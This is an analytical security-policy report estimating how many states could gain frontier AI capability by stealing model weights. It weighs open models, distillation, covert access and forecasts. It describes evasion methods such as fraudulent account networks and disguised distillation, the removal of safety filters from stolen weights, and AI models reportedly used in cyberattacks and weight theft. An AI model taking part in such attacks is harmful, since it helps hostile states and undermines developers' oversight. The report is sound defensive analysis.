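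East Germany provides the best statistical evidence. Glitz and Meyersson, in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), matched records of what its foreign intelligence service received from informants between 1970 and 1989 with the productivity of different industries. They estimated that the productivity gap with West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, though East Germany was still far behind after two decades of it. A small number of high-quality reports produced most of the gain, and industries already close to the West German level gained most.

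*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying weapons has become harder over time. Imperial Germany could match Britain's new battleship, HMS Dreadnought, within a few years. China struggled for much longer to match the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage. Gilli and Gilli attribute this to the growing complexity of modern weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to build them lies in engineers' experience and the routines of large organisations, so hackers can't download it.

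Unlike a bomb design or a set of aircraft drawings, a weight file is a finished product that works as soon as it runs. The thief doesn't need to understand how the developer trained it, just as a person who copies a program doesn't need to be able to write it. The developer has already used the experience that Gilli and Gilli consider so hard to steal to produce the weights. These cases suggest that a state needs years to benefit from stolen designs, and that weak states hardly benefit at all, but the same doesn't follow for weights.

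Stolen hacking tools are a closer comparison. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an attack tool that had belonged to the NSA. Four weeks later the WannaCry malware used it to spread to computers around the world. The US and British governments blamed North Korea, which had not needed to match the NSA's research to use the tool. But EternalBlue was tiny and ran on ordinary computers, so the comparison doesn't account for the chips a state would need to run stolen weights.

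The older cases are still a fair guide to two parts of the problem, getting chips and building the next model. Chips are much like uranium was for the Soviet Union, because a state cannot get them by stealing files and can spend years acquiring enough. Building the next model is much more like building a fighter. East Germany's experience suggests that stolen know-how helps most where a state is already close to the frontier, which again favours China over the others.

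### From theft to use

No state is publicly known to have stolen frontier weights, so nobody has published a measurement of how long a state would take to use them. The ranges below are estimates, counted from the day the thief has the complete file, and they assume a model of one to six terabytes.

| Starting position | First working copy | Useful scale | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has suitable Nvidia chips and engineers | Days to 2 weeks | 2 to 10 weeks | Testing, and moving other work off the chips |
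| Has chips of a different design, such as Huawei's | 1 to 6 weeks | 1 to 4 months | Adapting the software |
| Has almost no chips, wants about 1,000 | 1 to 6 months | 4 to 12 months | Buying and smuggling servers |
| Has almost no chips, wants tens of thousands | 1 to 6 months | 2 years or more | Building a data centre |

The short end of the range is plausible for a state that has chips. The smallest LLaMA model was running on a laptop about a week after the leak, and free software for running models has improved greatly since. The long end allows for an unusual architecture and a cautious intelligence service. Useful results may take longer still, because hackers and weapons scientists have to learn what the model is good for.

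Huawei's data centre at Horinger gives a rough idea of the minimum delays for a state without chips. Cottier and Bye assume that chips are deployed there four months after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* allows three months to fit out a finished building with servers, and finds that buildings at the site took about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation. Huawei had its own chips and the support of local government. A state under sanctions would have to buy chips through middlemen, but it would need only a few rooms of servers rather than a whole building. Getting a thousand chips running in four months therefore looks possible, and a year looks comfortable.

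These delays take up much of the model's useful life. If a stolen model is useful for twelve months, a state that already has chips can use it for roughly ten to eleven and a half months. A state that needs four to twelve months to find a thousand chips gets eight months at most, and possibly none. A state that has to build a large data centre first will finish it long after the model has lost its advantage, so a single theft can't make it a capable actor at that scale.

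Renting chips abroad would be quicker, and in principle a state could do it through a front company within weeks. But the owner of the chips or the owner's government might find the stolen weights. Using an ally's chips is safer, but the ally would probably want a copy of the weights. Russia has possible partners in China and in Kazakhstan, which is expanding its cooperation with Russia on AI. But Kazakhstan gets its advanced chips from the United States, and might lose access to more of them if it let Russia run stolen weights on them.

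A state can avoid most of the delay by buying the chips before it steals the weights. Servers for a thousand sessions cost about $32 million, and the state can run open models on them until the theft succeeds. A government that mounts an OC4 or OC5 operation against an AI company would presumably think of this. The range of four to twelve months therefore best fits opportunistic thefts, such as when an insider unexpectedly offers the file for sale, and cases where the state tried to get chips in advance and failed.

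## Subtracting what states can get without theft

A government that runs open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) already has much of the capability it hopes to steal. An estimate of what theft adds has to subtract that capability, along with whatever the state could copy by distillation or get by using the developer's own service.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

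Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares it with closed models, which users can reach only through a service. It finds the day a closed model first reached Kimi's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no open model had scored higher than Kimi.

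Other testers mostly find a larger gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, keeps some of its tests private so that developers can't train on them. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while the tests DeepSeek had chosen implied about two months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model equal overall to one OpenAI had released six months earlier. The most recent hacking comparison listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar gap, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025.

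| Tester | Date | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, using an Artificial Analysis index | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months (2 when the weights came out) |
| Epoch AI, hacking only | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, about 4 for hacking |
| AISI, hacking only | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
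| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | Average for the best open models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 came within a point of Claude Mythos Preview on a public mathematics test but scored about half as high on a private test of translating programs between languages. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models trailing by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Private tests should count for more, because a developer can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

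The ratings of Kimi K3.1 Pro vary just as much. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 at launch on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it came first among open models and only 13th overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions.

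Some analysts think the gap has nearly closed. After Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the same model at least four months behind and more likely six. The private test results are closer to thezvi's estimate. Most recent results fall between three and eight months. Five months seems a fair single figure for general ability, but six or seven is better for hacking.

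A gap of months can correspond to a large difference in performance. CAISI uses many models' results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, assuming that the odds of solving a task depend only on the difference between the two. This puts new and older models on one scale, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

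The gap also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights. If they stopped, other states could fall back on American open models. The best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in Raschka's comparison. China would lose much less, since its government could presumably still get the unpublished models from their developers.

### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

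The most detailed official account of distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency). The agencies allege that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

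Some details in the advisory are wrong. The agencies say that the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1 included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those came out in August and September 2025, according to Epoch AI's table of release dates. The general charge is still credible, because American developers had made similar charges in February. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax.

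Neither Beijing nor the six companies seem to have answered the advisory in detail. The closest thing to an official reply is probably the commerce ministry's October objection to the sanctions over the Ding case.

Calling distillation the core of these companies' work probably overstates its role. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, while a large model is typically pre-trained on more than ten trillion. A token of a strong model's reasoning can teach more than a token of ordinary web text, so the outputs may matter far more than their volume suggests, but they can't replace pre-training. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out about five weeks before Kimi K3, so its outputs can hardly have affected more than the last stage of training. thezvi likewise judged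 Kimi K3 to be "somewhat distilled" and closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training.

Nobody outside the companies can measure the gain from distillation precisely. Just Security notes that it probably depends on the ability the copier wants, the design of its model and its skill in using the data. The outputs are cheap. At Claude Opus 5.5's October 2026 price, 32 billion output tokens would cost about $640,000. But the copier also needs a good model of its own and the chips to train it, so among the likely thieves, distillation mainly helps China. A state with fewer chips could use a small set of outputs to improve an open model on a few tasks.

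Distillation does not copy capabilities that the supplier's filters block. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared models on 41 tasks that required turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best American models, tested with their filters off, did so on 20 tasks on average. The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the gap, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and so keep the answers out of the training data of anyone distilling its models.

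That explanation is plausible, but the protection may not last. The Next Web reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released three months later, scored 81 percent on a hacking test, up from 33 percent for Kimi K3. Moonshot AI had even reduced the new model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. A company can evidently build much of this ability through its own training, without what the filters withhold.

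Distillation also requires outputs from the original model, so outsiders cannot distill a model that its developer never offers to customers.

An estimate should avoid subtracting the same capability twice. Moonshot publishes its weights, so any capability Kimi gained by distilling Claude is available to every state that downloads Kimi. For Russia or Iran, the measured gap between open and closed models therefore already reflects most of the benefit of Chinese distillation.

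### Paid and covert access

A state can use the best released model immediately, without any AI chips of its own, by becoming a customer, openly or through a front company. Suppose it runs a thousand sessions around the clock, each producing 50 tokens per second. At the same Opus price, the output would cost about $2.6 million a month, before any charge for input. A year of that would cost about as much as the roughly $32 million in servers that a thief would need to run the same number of sessions, so saving money is a poor reason to steal a released model.

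However, the supplier can monitor a customer and cut off access, and governments can intervene too. The United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). The September advisory recommends that suppliers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so a covert customer can't be sure of getting answers as good as everyone else's.

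Covert access is hard to stop altogether. Chinese companies get around geographic restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations" according to NSA, CISA and FBI. Just Security describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests to hide it. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. Such a network is good enough for collecting training data but much worse for secret operations, because the supplier can read the requests and may recognise them later.

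For hacking, a weaker open model can be more useful than a stronger hosted one. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks in the British and American tests, while the public versions of the American models run with filters. A state that steals the weights gets the stronger model without the filters.

Hosted access should not reduce the count of states that theft adds, because a state that depends on the supplier's permission is not a capable actor. But it does reduce how much theft adds to what a state can do. A US ally with reliable access to Claude or GPT might count as a new capable actor after a theft but gain little beyond independence and secrecy.

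### The routes compared with theft

| Route | Capability gained | Delay | Cost | Independence from the supplier | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A model 3 to 8 months behind the best released one | Days to weeks if the state has chips | About $32 million in servers for 1,000 sessions | Complete | Almost none |
| Distillation | Part of the copied model's ability, and little of what its filters block | Weeks to months for collecting outputs and training | Perhaps $1 million for outputs, plus a base model and training chips | Complete after training, but each update needs new outputs | High for large campaigns, with few penalties so far |
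| Hosted access, paid or covert | The best released model, with filters | Almost none | At least $2.6 million a month for 1,000 sessions | None | High for prolonged misuse, lower for ordinary-looking requests |
| Theft | The full model, possibly an unreleased one, with removable filters | Months or years for the operation, then weeks to a year for setting up | Up to $10 million for an OC4 operation or $1 billion for OC5, plus servers | Complete, but the copy ages | Low in the first year for a competent service |

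The costs are rough estimates, and the chances of detection are judgements. Open weights are by far the easiest to use. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers without using Z.ai's service. Kimi K3's licence is no obstacle, because TechInformed reports that its commercial conditions don't apply to internal use, and an intelligence service would probably ignore them if they did.

### How many months theft buys

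Suppose open models trail closed ones by four months. A company releases a new model on 1 January, and a state that already has chips steals it the same day and has it running at useful scale on 1 February. On 1 May somebody publishes an equally good open model. The theft has given the state three months with a better model than it could have downloaded.

In general, the useful time is L + e − d months, or zero if that is negative. L is the number of months by which open models trail, e is how many months before release the state steals the model (negative if after), and d is how many months it takes to get the model running. If the state in the example steals the model two months after release, it gains one month. If it steals the model on release day but needs six months to find servers, it gains nothing.

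A stolen model stays near the frontier for perhaps six to twelve months, but open models will usually match it sooner, ending the advantage gained from the theft. A state with lasting access to the company's systems can extend that advantage by stealing newer models. If the state in the example steals every new model on release day, it can stay up to three months ahead of open models for as long as the access lasts.

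The subtraction also depends on how strictly an assessor defines the frontier. If a model three months behind the best still counts, Kimi K3.1 Pro qualifies, so any state with enough chips to run it already counts as capable, and theft adds almost no states. If only the newest models count, theft can add states, but each one counts only briefly unless it steals again. An assessor should choose the cut-off before estimating anything else, because moving it by a few months can change the estimate more than any plausible change in the companies' security.

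### Why a few months might be decisive

The main objection is that a month's lead near the frontier matters more than it used to. thezvi accepts that the gap has shrunk but adds that "the months are denser now". If AI models do most of the work of AI research, the advantage from a stolen model could compound. Suppose the model lets a state's researchers work three times as fast. In three months they would do nine months' work, putting them six months ahead of where they would otherwise have been. They could then use what they had built to work even faster.

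This argument is weak for Russia, Iran and North Korea, which have too few chips for the experiments. It should be taken seriously for China, which has enough chips to benefit, but the company it stole from would have the same model and probably more chips. The theft would help China keep up, but by itself would be unlikely to put China ahead.

Automated research would also make past gaps a poor guide to future ones. If automation sped up the leading American companies but not the developers of open models, the gap between them could grow from five months to a year or more. Theft would then add much more than the example suggests, and would do so at the time when a lead mattered most.

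A lead of a few months over open models could matter in hacking even without automated research. AISI describes this lead as time for defenders to fix their systems with the best closed models before attackers get equally good open ones. A state that steals one of those closed models takes that time away, and the footholds it gains in other countries' networks may last for years. But according to Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 has already turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The advantage of a stolen model would lie in flaws too hard for open models to find or exploit.

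The other objection is that companies never release their strongest models, such as the one Anthropic disclosed in August. All the measured gaps compare open models with closed ones that customers or testers could use, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Outsiders can't distil or rent an unreleased model, so stealing one would save a state all the time that open models take to match it. In the formula, the state in the example gains seven months instead of three if it steals a model four months before release.

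The objection is right that an internal model is a valuable target, but such models are also the easiest to isolate. If companies protect them first, thieves will mostly get released models, and the lead from theft will be close to the measured gap. If companies don't, it is reasonable to assume that stealing an internal model gives a lead of eight to twelve months.

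## Counting the states that theft could add, and how soon

To estimate how many states theft could add, multiply four probabilities for each state, then add up the results:

Expected added states by date t = Σ T × S(t) × U × N(t)

T is the chance that a state tries to steal frontier weights. S(t) is the chance that it succeeds by date t if it tries, and U is the chance that it can then run the model at the required scale. N(t) is the chance that it would not have had the same capability by date t without theft. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For example, U for Russia is the chance that Russia could run a model it had just stolen, and a government that planned the theft would probably have bought servers in advance.

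A state with a 50 percent chance of trying, 20 percent of succeeding, 80 percent of being able to use the model and 90 percent of lacking it otherwise adds about 0.07 to the expected number of new capable states. That number is an average, so a total of 0.3 could mean a 30 percent chance of one new state or a 3 percent chance of ten.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Five attempts at 10 percent each give a 41 percent chance, and five at 2 percent give about 10 percent. When p is small, this chance is roughly n × p, so a state can partly make up for better defences by trying more often.

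Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a company's defences are equally likely to be weak or sound, and each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success if they are weak and no chance if they are sound. One attempt then has a 10 percent chance, as before, but five attempts have only a 34 percent chance of at least one success, because repeated failure suggests the defences are sound. The simple formula therefore tends to overstate what a persistent attacker can achieve against one company. It is more accurate if the attacker changes its target and method each time.

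### The assumptions

This count treats a state as a capable actor if it can run at least 1,000 AI agents at once on a model better than any it could download, build or get from an ally without theft. It covers two windows, both starting in December 2026, with one ending in December 2027 and the other in December 2029. The count for each window includes every state that theft brings to this level during that window, even if the state later falls below it. Both counts exclude the United States because it already qualifies.

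The middle powers are Israel, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Canada, South Korea, India and Vietnam. They differ a lot in skill and hardware, so the inputs for them are averages.

"Hardened" means that every company with a comparable model has SL4 or SL5 protection from the first day. No company is known to have this protection, so the hardened columns show the effect it would have and are not a forecast.

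All the inputs below are the author's assumptions, based on the evidence in the earlier sections. Each is a central percentage, followed by low and high values in brackets.

| State | Tries, current | Succeeds per year, current | Tries, hardened | Succeeds per year, hardened | Can use it | Would lack it otherwise, 1 year | Would lack it otherwise, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 70 (40–95) | 25 (8–60) | 35 (20–80) | 13 (5–29) | 95 (90–100) | 70 (40–90) | 40 (15–70) |
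| Russia | 40 (15–80) | 15 (5–45) | 15 (5–50) | 13 (5–29) | 70 (40–90) | 90 (70–100) | 70 (40–90) |
| North Korea | 30 (10–70) | 6 (2–20) | 20 (5–50) | 2 (0.5–8) | 30 (10–60) | 90 (70–100) | 70 (40–90) |
| Iran | 20 (5–50) | 3 (1–10) | 10 (2–30) | 1 (0.5–4) | 30 (10–60) | 90 (70–100) | 70 (40–90) |
| Each middle power | 10 (2–25) | 5 (1–15) | 5 (1–15) | 2 (0.5–8) | 80 (50–95) | 90 (70–100) | 70 (40–90) |

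China's 25 percent chance of success per year under current security is about what it would get from three ordinary operations a year, each with a 9 percent chance. Against hardened targets, China and Russia would have to use one of their few top-priority operations, so they are less likely to try. If such an operation has a 25 percent chance of success within two years, which is within the range given earlier for SL5, the chance is about 13 percent per year. Russia's success rate is only slightly lower against hardened targets because the figures in the hardened column are for a much bigger operation.

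The evidence that states are trying to get into AI companies is fairly good. Gekker and colleagues write that states actively seek access to American AI technology by recruiting insiders and by applying for remote jobs under false pretences. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock market listing, said people using false identities had already sought jobs there and warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees after they join. Constantin also mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff of the software company Palantir, and a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. None of this shows a state going after weights specifically, which is why even China's chance of trying to steal them is only 70 percent.

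States may now have more reason to steal model weights. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Faisal. An intelligence service that had collected encrypted messages for years would want those discoveries, or a model that could reproduce them.

The chance that a state would lack the capability without theft falls over time, because open models or the state's own industry may catch up. It falls fastest for China, whose companies already build models a few months behind the best. For the other states, it depends mainly on whether open models reach the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models as real but narrowing.

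### The count

| | 1 year, current | 3 years, current | 1 year, hardened | 3 years, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Russia | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| North Korea | under 0.01 | 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Iran | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Ten middle powers together | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Total, central inputs** | **0.20** | **0.32** | **0.05** | **0.09** |
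| Total, all inputs low | 0.01 | 0.02 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Total, all inputs high | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With central inputs and current security, the expected number of states that theft adds by the end of 2029 is about a third. If the states' chances are independent, the chance that it adds none is 71 percent. The low and high totals, 0.02 and 2.2, require every input to be at its extreme at once, which is very unlikely, so the plausible range is narrower.

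Theft is much more likely than these totals suggest. The same inputs give a 28 percent chance that at least one state steals a frontier model within a year and a 59 percent chance within three years. The chance passes 50 percent around early 2029. The expected number of listed states that steal a model by the end of 2029 is 0.77, but fewer than half of those thefts add a capable actor.

The total for three years is only about 1.6 times the total for one. China's contribution rises only from 0.12 to 0.15, because its growing chance of successful theft is nearly offset by its growing chance of catching up without it. Theft would therefore mostly give China sooner what it may well get anyway. A state that already has chips would need roughly two to ten weeks after the theft to reach useful scale, so the operation to steal the weights would take most of the time.

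Hardening cuts the three-year total by about 70 percent if it is in place from the start. If it arrives everywhere after two years, the total falls only from 0.32 to about 0.26, because most of the risk comes in those first two years. Even a two-year timeline may be optimistic, since Thiergart and colleagues aim for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Modest improvements in 2027 could easily reduce the three-year total more than excellent protection in 2029.

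These totals include states that qualify only briefly. If a single theft keeps a state ahead of open models for three months, that is one-twelfth of a three-year window. The expected number of added states on any given day near the end of 2029 would then be about 0.03 if no state steals more than once, and close to 0.32 if every thief keeps its access and takes each new model. For planning around lasting changes in the balance of power, a figure between these two is better, and it should be closer to the lower one if companies get better at detecting intruders.

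### Whether the best thieves gain the least

The states best at stealing weights are arguably near the frontier already, while those with the most to gain lack the chips to use the weights. If so, theft would add few capable states, no matter how bad security was. This fits China, North Korea and Iran fairly well. With the central three-year inputs, a successful theft adds an average of 0.38 capable actors if the thief is China and 0.21 if it is North Korea or Iran.

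Russia is the main exception. It is probably an OC5 state and is far from building its own frontier model, but it probably has enough chips to run 1,000 agents. A successful Russian theft adds 0.49 of a capable actor. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a question on whether Russian hackers will be publicly blamed before 2030 for taking a leading company's weights. The question includes a good argument that Russia might try because it has too few chips to train a frontier model but could gain a great deal by stealing one and running as many copies as its chips allow.

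The middle powers don't fit the claim either. They gain the most per theft, at 0.56, because many of them have chips and few have competitive models. Their contribution is small mainly because most are American allies with good legal access and a lot to lose if caught. A serious break with Washington, or an American decision to cut off access, could change that quickly. If each middle power's chance of attempting a theft rose from 10 to 25 percent, the group's three-year contribution would rise from 0.08 to 0.20, more than China's.

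The claim is much stronger if a capable state must be able to run 100,000 agents at once. That would take more than 90,000 H100s, which rules out Russia, Iran, North Korea and probably every middle power except South Korea. The three-year total then falls from 0.32 to about 0.15, nearly all of it from China. If China's own models already make it a capable actor, the total falls to about 0.01.

### Which input matters most

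Each total below is the three-year count under current security, with one input set to its low or high value for every state and the others held at their central values.

| Input | Total with low values | Total with high values |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per year | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Chance of trying | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Chance of lacking the capability otherwise | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Chance of being able to use the model | 0.24 | 0.38 |

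The chance that an attempted theft succeeds matters most, which supports spending on security and on realistic tests of it. The chance that a state tries matters almost as much, and outsiders know very little about it. Deterrence could therefore help about as much as better defences, if it works on states that already spy on each other constantly.

The ability to use the model matters least only because the threshold is low. If the threshold were 100,000 agents, this ability would determine the result for almost every state.

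The definition of the frontier can matter more than all four inputs, because theft adds almost no states if a model three months behind the best still counts. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the case for treating weights as state secrets depends on the best capabilities staying closed. That argument is right about the number of states but weaker about harm, since even a short lead could matter a lot in hacking.

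### When one theft adds several states

The count so far assumes that each state must steal the weights itself. Links between states' chances of success don't change the expected total. For example, if several states exploit the same flaw at the same company, it becomes more likely both that several succeed and that none do. Onward transfer from one state to another raises the expected total, because the formula leaves out states that get the weights this way.

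In the simplest case, one government gives or trades its copy to another. China might trade Russia a copy for military technology, or North Korea might sell one for money or fuel. If one in five states that steal a model passes its copy to one other state, and there is a 50 percent chance that the recipient can use it and has no other route to the capability, transfers add about 0.08 states to the three-year total. A recipient that has chips can start using the copy within weeks.

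Countries outside the race to build advanced AI would probably also buy a stolen model, though *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* assumes that only countries in the race would. A rich country outside the race may have no other way to get a frontier model that nobody else can switch off, whereas a country in the race can build something similar within months. A lack of willing sellers probably limits sales more than a lack of buyers, because every buyer is another party that could reveal the theft.

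A state that stole weights could also share part of the benefit with an ally without handing them over. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed what it distilled from American models, other Chinese developers can freely distil from it. Similarly, the state could train a smaller model for its ally on the stolen model's outputs. The ally would need fewer chips to run it than to run the original. Whether the ally then counted as a capable actor would depend on how much ability the smaller model had lost.

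A public leak is much less likely but would have a far larger effect. If the weights of a current frontier model appeared online, any state with enough chips could use them. With the central three-year inputs, a leak would add about 6.5 of the states in the table, and others outside it. If 5 percent of the cases in which some state steals a model lead to a public leak, the chance of a leak by the end of 2029 is 3 percent, which adds 0.19 states to the expected total.

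Most thieves would want to keep a stolen model secret, but they could still lose control of it. Even the NSA, one of the world's most capable intelligence services, lost control of its hacking tool EternalBlue, which then became public. Other spies would also target a stolen model, and Iran or North Korea might guard it less well than the company it came from.

Including gifts, sales and leaks raises the three-year total from 0.32 to about 0.6. The extra 0.27 is less reliable than the rest because it depends on guesses about events with almost no precedent. Still, it gives planners some reason to prepare for two different outcomes, one in which theft adds no states or only one, and another in which it adds half a dozen within weeks.

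### Published forecasts

The best-known forecast of weight theft is in AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, in which China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027. Dean (2025) explains the reasoning in *Security Forecast*, which draws partly on polls of security specialists. The central inputs above are less pessimistic and give China about an 18 percent chance of stealing a frontier model by December 2027.

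The scenario's checkable predictions have had mixed results. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If the theft were delayed in proportion, it would happen in early 2028. But the scenario's security predictions have done better than its capability predictions, according to *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, was finding thousands of zero-days about a year earlier than the scenario predicted a model would.

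Defences are behind Dean's schedule. He expected the leading American company to be at about SL3.3 by December 2026 and at SL5 a year later. The reported ratings are at or just below SL3, and SL5 by December 2027 now looks unachievable. The AI Futures Project also found that the top American companies are only zero to two months apart, closer than the three to nine months in the scenario, so a thief has more companies to choose from. These results make a theft in 2027 or 2028 more plausible than the slower pace of AI progress alone would suggest.

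Dean's polls are a useful check, although the respondents attended AI security workshops and are probably more worried than most specialists. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents (78 percent) agreed that a state would most likely steal weights from an American company before 2030. This percentage is the share who thought theft was likely, not the probability of theft. The 59 percent estimate above is consistent with their view.

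In January 2025, ten people estimated a 47 percent chance that, if a state stole model weights in 2027, the US government would learn of it within a month. They also put the chance that a very large data centre would meet SL5 before 2028 at 42 percent, which now seems much too high.

Forecasts also differ in what they mean by secure. Dean counts a system as reaching a security level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping a matching attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. An attacker who kept trying for two years would succeed about 46 percent of the time, if each two-month period were independent. AI safety researchers have discussed a stricter definition of "state-proof" security, which requires even a top-priority Chinese operation to fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years. Two forecasters could agree that a company will reach "level 5" by 2029 and still disagree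 threefold about how often China would succeed.

Forecasting platforms offer little evidence so far. The Manifold question about Russia stood at 50 percent in December 2025, but only three people had traded on it. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a question about whether weights from a frontier company will be stolen or leaked before 2030, but it had only six forecasters in December 2024. An employee who leaked a model online would also resolve the question as yes, without any state involvement.

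The closest question with a reasonable number of traders, also on Manifold, is whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that hackers have stolen a proprietary model's weights. It stood at 41 percent in May 2026, and with less than four weeks left, none of the four companies has made such an announcement. That estimate looks far too high in hindsight and probably was at the time. Even with a 28 percent chance of theft in a year and a 15 percent chance that the public would learn of it in that time, the chance of both is only about 4 percent. Some traders made this argument, pointing out that the theft has to succeed, include weights and become public.

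| Forecast | Made | Figure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals the top US model in early 2027 (Dean) | April 2025 | Scenario, no probability | Open |
| A state most likely steals US frontier weights before 2030 (poll in Dean) | November 2024 | 78% of 27 people agree | Open |
| Russia is publicly blamed for stealing weights before 2030 (Manifold) | December 2025 | 50%, 3 traders | Open |
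| A major company announces a theft of weights before 2027 (Manifold) | May 2026 | 41% | No announcement, nearly over |

Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, did better on one narrower question and look likely to do better on another. *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) covered a leak or hack of one model within eight months. Forecasters gave it a 1 percent chance, and it didn't happen. The other question is whether there will be confirmation by the end of 2026 that the AI models behind the Hugging Face attack also took OpenAI's weights. Forecasters put the chance at 7 percent in September 2026. Both forecasts gave low probabilities to specific events over short periods, so they provide little evidence about whether forecasters can judge the risk of theft by a state over several years.

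State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model within about a year. Of the report's 69 past forecasts, 33 (48 percent) came fully true. Those forecasts covered subjects as different as film effects and chip company takeovers, so the 48 percent is not an estimate of the chance of theft. The forecast would also come true if the attacker were not a state.

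### Signs that should change the estimate

The most useful signs are those that would look different if an input were wrong.

| Sign | Input affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A government or company confirms that a state stole frontier weights | Trying and success, for every state | Up |
| Skilled outside testers fail to remove a dummy weight file from all the leading companies | Success | Down |
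| Prosecutors charge someone with access to weights with working for a foreign service | Trying and success | Up |
| Open models come within two months of the best closed ones on private tests | Lacking the capability otherwise | Sharply down |
| Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights | Lacking the capability otherwise, for every state but China | Up |
| Russia, Iran or North Korea gets thousands of AI chips with no clear commercial use | Trying and ability to use the model | Up |
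| An unknown AI service responds to a developer's secret passphrase | Onward transfer | Up |

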